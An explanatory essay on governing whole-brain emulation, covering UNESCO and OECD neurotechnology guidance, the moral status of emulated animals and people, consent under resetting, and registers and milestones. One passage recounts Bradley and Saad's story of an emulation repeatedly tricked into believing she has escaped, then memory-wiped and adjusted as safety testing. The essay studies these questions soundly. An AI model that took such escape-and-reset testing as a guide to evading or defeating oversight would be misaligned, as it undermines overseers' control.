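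In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. UNESCO has 194 member states, including China. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes the recommendation as non-binding guidance on which countries can base national policies. The recommendation also addresses research organisations and private companies, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

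UNESCO seems to have dropped emulation from its definition of neurotechnology while developing its recommendation. *Ethical Issues of Neurotechnology* (2021), a report by UNESCO's bioethics committee, used a definition that included emulating the neural systems of animals and humans. The definition in the May 2025 draft, quoted in The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025), instead covers hardware and software that "directly measure, access, monitor, analyze, predict or modulate the nervous system". That might include software that predicts a living patient's brain activity, but an emulation of a dead person has no nervous system to measure or modulate.

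A January 2026 brochure on the adopted text, from the Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO, describes neurotechnologies as things that interact with the human nervous system and mentions neither simulation nor emulation. The OECD's 2019 recommendation includes the word "emulate", but the short description of the field on the OECD's *Responsible innovation* web page omits it.

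| Text | Binding? | Simulation or emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon 2020's civilian-only rule | Yes, for projects it funded | Covered like any other funded research |
| Human Brain Project's dual-use opinion (2018) | No | Definition covers "brain inspired" computing |
| OECD recommendation (2019) | No | Definition includes "emulate", for humans only |
| UNESCO recommendation (2025) | No | Absent from the draft definition and the brochure |

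The UNESCO recommendation may still protect the scans. According to the brochure, neural data includes information about the structure of the nervous system, and a connectome fits that description. Under the recommendation, governments should require explicit consent or another legal basis before anyone collects, processes or shares such data. They should also forbid employers to use workers' neural data for purposes the workers have not agreed to. That ban seems hard to apply to an emulated worker, since its employer could not run it without processing all of its neural data.

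### Should an emulated mouse count as a mouse?

These recommendations mainly protect living people and, in some cases, the person whose brain researchers scanned, but they offer little protection to the emulation itself. Sandberg said that if he pinched a laboratory rat's tail, it would squeal and run away, and this would be a serious matter under the rules on animal research. In an article carried by MacSurfer, he asks what should happen if he puts on virtual reality gloves and pinches a simulated rat's tail.

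*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Sandberg told Gizmodo that it might be best to "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental processes" as the original. On that assumption, an experiment too cruel for a rat would also be too cruel for an emulated rat. He also suggests virtual painkillers. Researchers could completely block the output of an emulation's pain pathways without the side effects that any drug would have, but they would first have to know which activity produces pain.

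The principle works well for accurate emulations but is hard to apply to crude ones. Fudan's Digital Brain has as many neurons as a human brain, but its wiring is statistical and it cannot learn, so treating it like a person would be absurd. Someone therefore has to decide how accurate a model must be before the principle applies, but nobody knows which details matter for suffering.

Crude emulations could be worse off than accurate ones. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who studies consciousness, compares early artificial minds to infants with severe cognitive impairments. The artificial minds might experience their own defects and would have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. In 2021 he called for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

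Bradley and Saad argue for delaying such systems until people have solved the ethical problems. They think a system merits moral consideration if it has a non-negligible chance of having interests. In their story about an emulation named Emma, a company repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped, then erases her memory and adjusts her brain if she makes the wrong choice. It also induces stress or fear when she has forbidden thoughts. The company does some of this testing because safety regulations require it. Rules meant to protect the public could therefore require companies to treat emulations in ways that would be illegal if done to a person. Bradley and Saad claim that making an emulation safe without mistreating it would be very difficult, though they don't claim it is impossible.

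*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* makes a more general argument. Two beings deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. Some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any such way, so they would deserve similar consideration. The argument is valid, but anyone who thinks emulations cannot be conscious will say that their lack of consciousness is the relevant difference.

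Some philosophers think a simulated brain would not feel anything, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet, because they believe consciousness depends on biology. Integrated information theory, a prominent scientific theory of consciousness, gives another reason for doubt. It ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of the hardware, so an emulation on ordinary chips would have almost no consciousness, however human its behaviour. The same emulation might be conscious on a neuromorphic machine, if its circuits were connected like those of a brain. Many other philosophers think that whatever reproduces the brain's causal organisation would also reproduce its experiences.

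Researchers cannot determine whether an emulation is conscious by asking it. An accurate emulation of a person would say it was conscious even if it wasn't, because the original person would have said so.

Easy precautions make sense even for someone who is fairly sure emulations feel nothing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that emulated mice feel pain as real mice do. A painful experiment on 10,000 copies would cause as much expected suffering as the same experiment on 100 real mice. Blocking the pain pathways might take almost no effort. A moratorium needs a stronger justification, because emulated animals could replace many living ones and help researchers treat brain diseases.

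Researchers who now simulate brain diseases seldom discuss the issue. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (an earlier version of Bradley and Saad's paper, 2024) cites a supercomputer study of Parkinson's disease in which the researchers remark that virtual interventions have no limitations, unlike interventions on people. That is reasonable for current models, but it would be much less reasonable for an accurate emulation of a patient.

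### Copying, pausing and deleting

Research ethics rules assume that each subject has one body and one life. European law, for example, requires scientists to replace, reduce and refine animal experiments wherever possible, and computer models are a standard replacement. An ethics committee would therefore probably welcome a proposal to replace real mice with emulated ones, and its rules would give it no reason to ask how the researchers planned to treat the emulated ones.

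Copying makes it unclear how to count subjects. If a scientist emulates one mouse and runs 10,000 copies in the same painful experiment, reducing the number of animals could mean using fewer scans, fewer copies or fewer hours of simulated pain. Copies of an emulated person would start out identical but soon have different experiences, and they might disagree about whether to continue. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, lists the legal and personal identity of parallel copies among the questions he raises. It also includes the question of what happens if someone "kills" one version and leaves the others running.

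Resetting undermines consent. A human volunteer can normally leave a study at any time, and the researchers know that they refused. The owner of an emulation could restore it to a moment before the refusal and ask again in slightly different words. If it refused nine times out of ten, the chance of getting at least one yes in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

The owner could then save the version that agreed and present it to an ethics committee as a willing participant. The committee would need a record of every run, including the ones the owner had deleted, to notice the problem.

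Resetting could also hide harm. If an emulation's owner restored an earlier state after a painful experiment, someone examining the emulation would find no injury and no memory of pain. Bradley and Saad describe a gentler version, where the company keeps returning Emma to a state in which she thinks she has just had a nap after a nice holiday, so she would report being well rested every time anyone asked.

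It is unclear whether deleting an emulation is worse than pausing it. A paused emulation feels nothing, and its owner could restart it years later, so pausing may be closer to an anaesthetic than to death. But never restarting it is much the same as deleting it. A bankrupt company might also be unable to pay to store a paused emulation.

Data protection rights would cause a further problem. The OECD wants people to have options for deleting their personal data. Deleting the images would be a sensible remedy for someone who regretted agreeing to a scan, but deleting a running emulation might kill someone. The donor would be dead, and if relatives asked for deletion, the emulation, which would remember being the donor, could oppose them.

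Even a surprise inspection would work differently, because an emulation may not run at human speed. At the speed of Fudan's Digital Brain, an inspector who watched for 24 hours would see only 12 to 22 minutes of the emulation's life. At five times human speed, an emulation left running from Friday evening to Monday morning would experience more than 12 days. These examples suggest that ordinary supervision would offer conscious emulations little protection. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that writers on emulation have paid too little attention to how vulnerable such emulations would be.

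### Review boards, registers and animal milestones

The simplest way to supervise experiments on emulations would be to have existing ethics committees review them. If they applied Sandberg's principle, they would treat a proposal for an emulated mouse much like one for a living mouse. This would catch cruel or careless experiments at universities, where researchers already submit their plans for approval, but not private projects that no committee had to approve. It would also do little about power, because a committee might approve a harmless experiment without asking who could copy the emulation afterwards.

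The EU advisory body that the Human Brain Project's ethics team proposed would directly examine military and security uses. It could notice patterns across projects, such as several laboratories developing parts of the same system. But it would see only EU-funded research, and most organisations rich enough to build a human emulation could pay for it themselves.

Registers could help regulators find out who is working on emulation. The closest international recommendation is the OECD's principle that brain data should be traceable. A register of complete mammalian brain scans would have few entries for a long time, and regulators could use it to see who held the data needed for an emulation. It would not reveal whether an employee had copied the finished model, and it would not cover AI systems that use only a few mechanisms from the brain.

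Clinical trials offer a useful precedent for registering emulation projects. Many researchers register their trials because leading journals refuse to publish unregistered ones and regulators require registration for many drug studies. An organisation that wanted to keep its emulation secret would have no paper to publish and no drug to get approved, so it would register only if it feared some other penalty.

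Animal emulations could serve as a warning to the public without any new institution. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company emulates flies, mice and rhesus monkeys before it tries a human. Real projects will probably start with small animals too. The next table shows how much each success would reveal.

| Emulation | Neurons | What it would show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 166,000 | A wiring map can produce a working emulation | Whether the method works for mammals |
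| Mouse | 70 million | Researchers understand how mammalian synapses change | Whether anyone can afford to scan a human brain |
| Rhesus monkey | 6.4 billion | The method works in a large brain similar to ours | Language and other human abilities |

Early milestones give more warning but less information. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which Ulnicane describes. Governments know too little to regulate a new technology, and by the time they know enough, it may be too established to change. After a fly emulation, many people could reasonably say that a human one was still decades away, but a mouse emulation that learned normally would be much harder to dismiss. On Schons's optimistic dates, a mouse emulation would still leave about ten years or more to prepare, though advanced AI could shorten that to a year or two.

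People would also have to agree that a milestone had happened. Bradley and Saad wrote in 2024 that researchers had recently achieved a whole-brain simulation of a nematode worm. Nobody has emulated one by the stricter standard that Zanichelli and colleagues use. The dispute over Eon's fly shows how a company could announce a milestone too early, and after a few false alarms the public might ignore a real one. A secretive project could also emulate a mouse brain without announcing it. If partial emulations are the main danger, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, even a prompt announcement would come too late.

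A simulated monkey brain would be the clearest warning, but it is also the easiest step to skip. Schons's dates go straight from a mouse to a human. A monkey's brain is about a fifteenth the size of a human's, so mapping one could still cost billions of dollars, and experiments on primates face more public opposition than experiments on mice. A company that already had a working mouse simulation might spend the money on a human brain instead.
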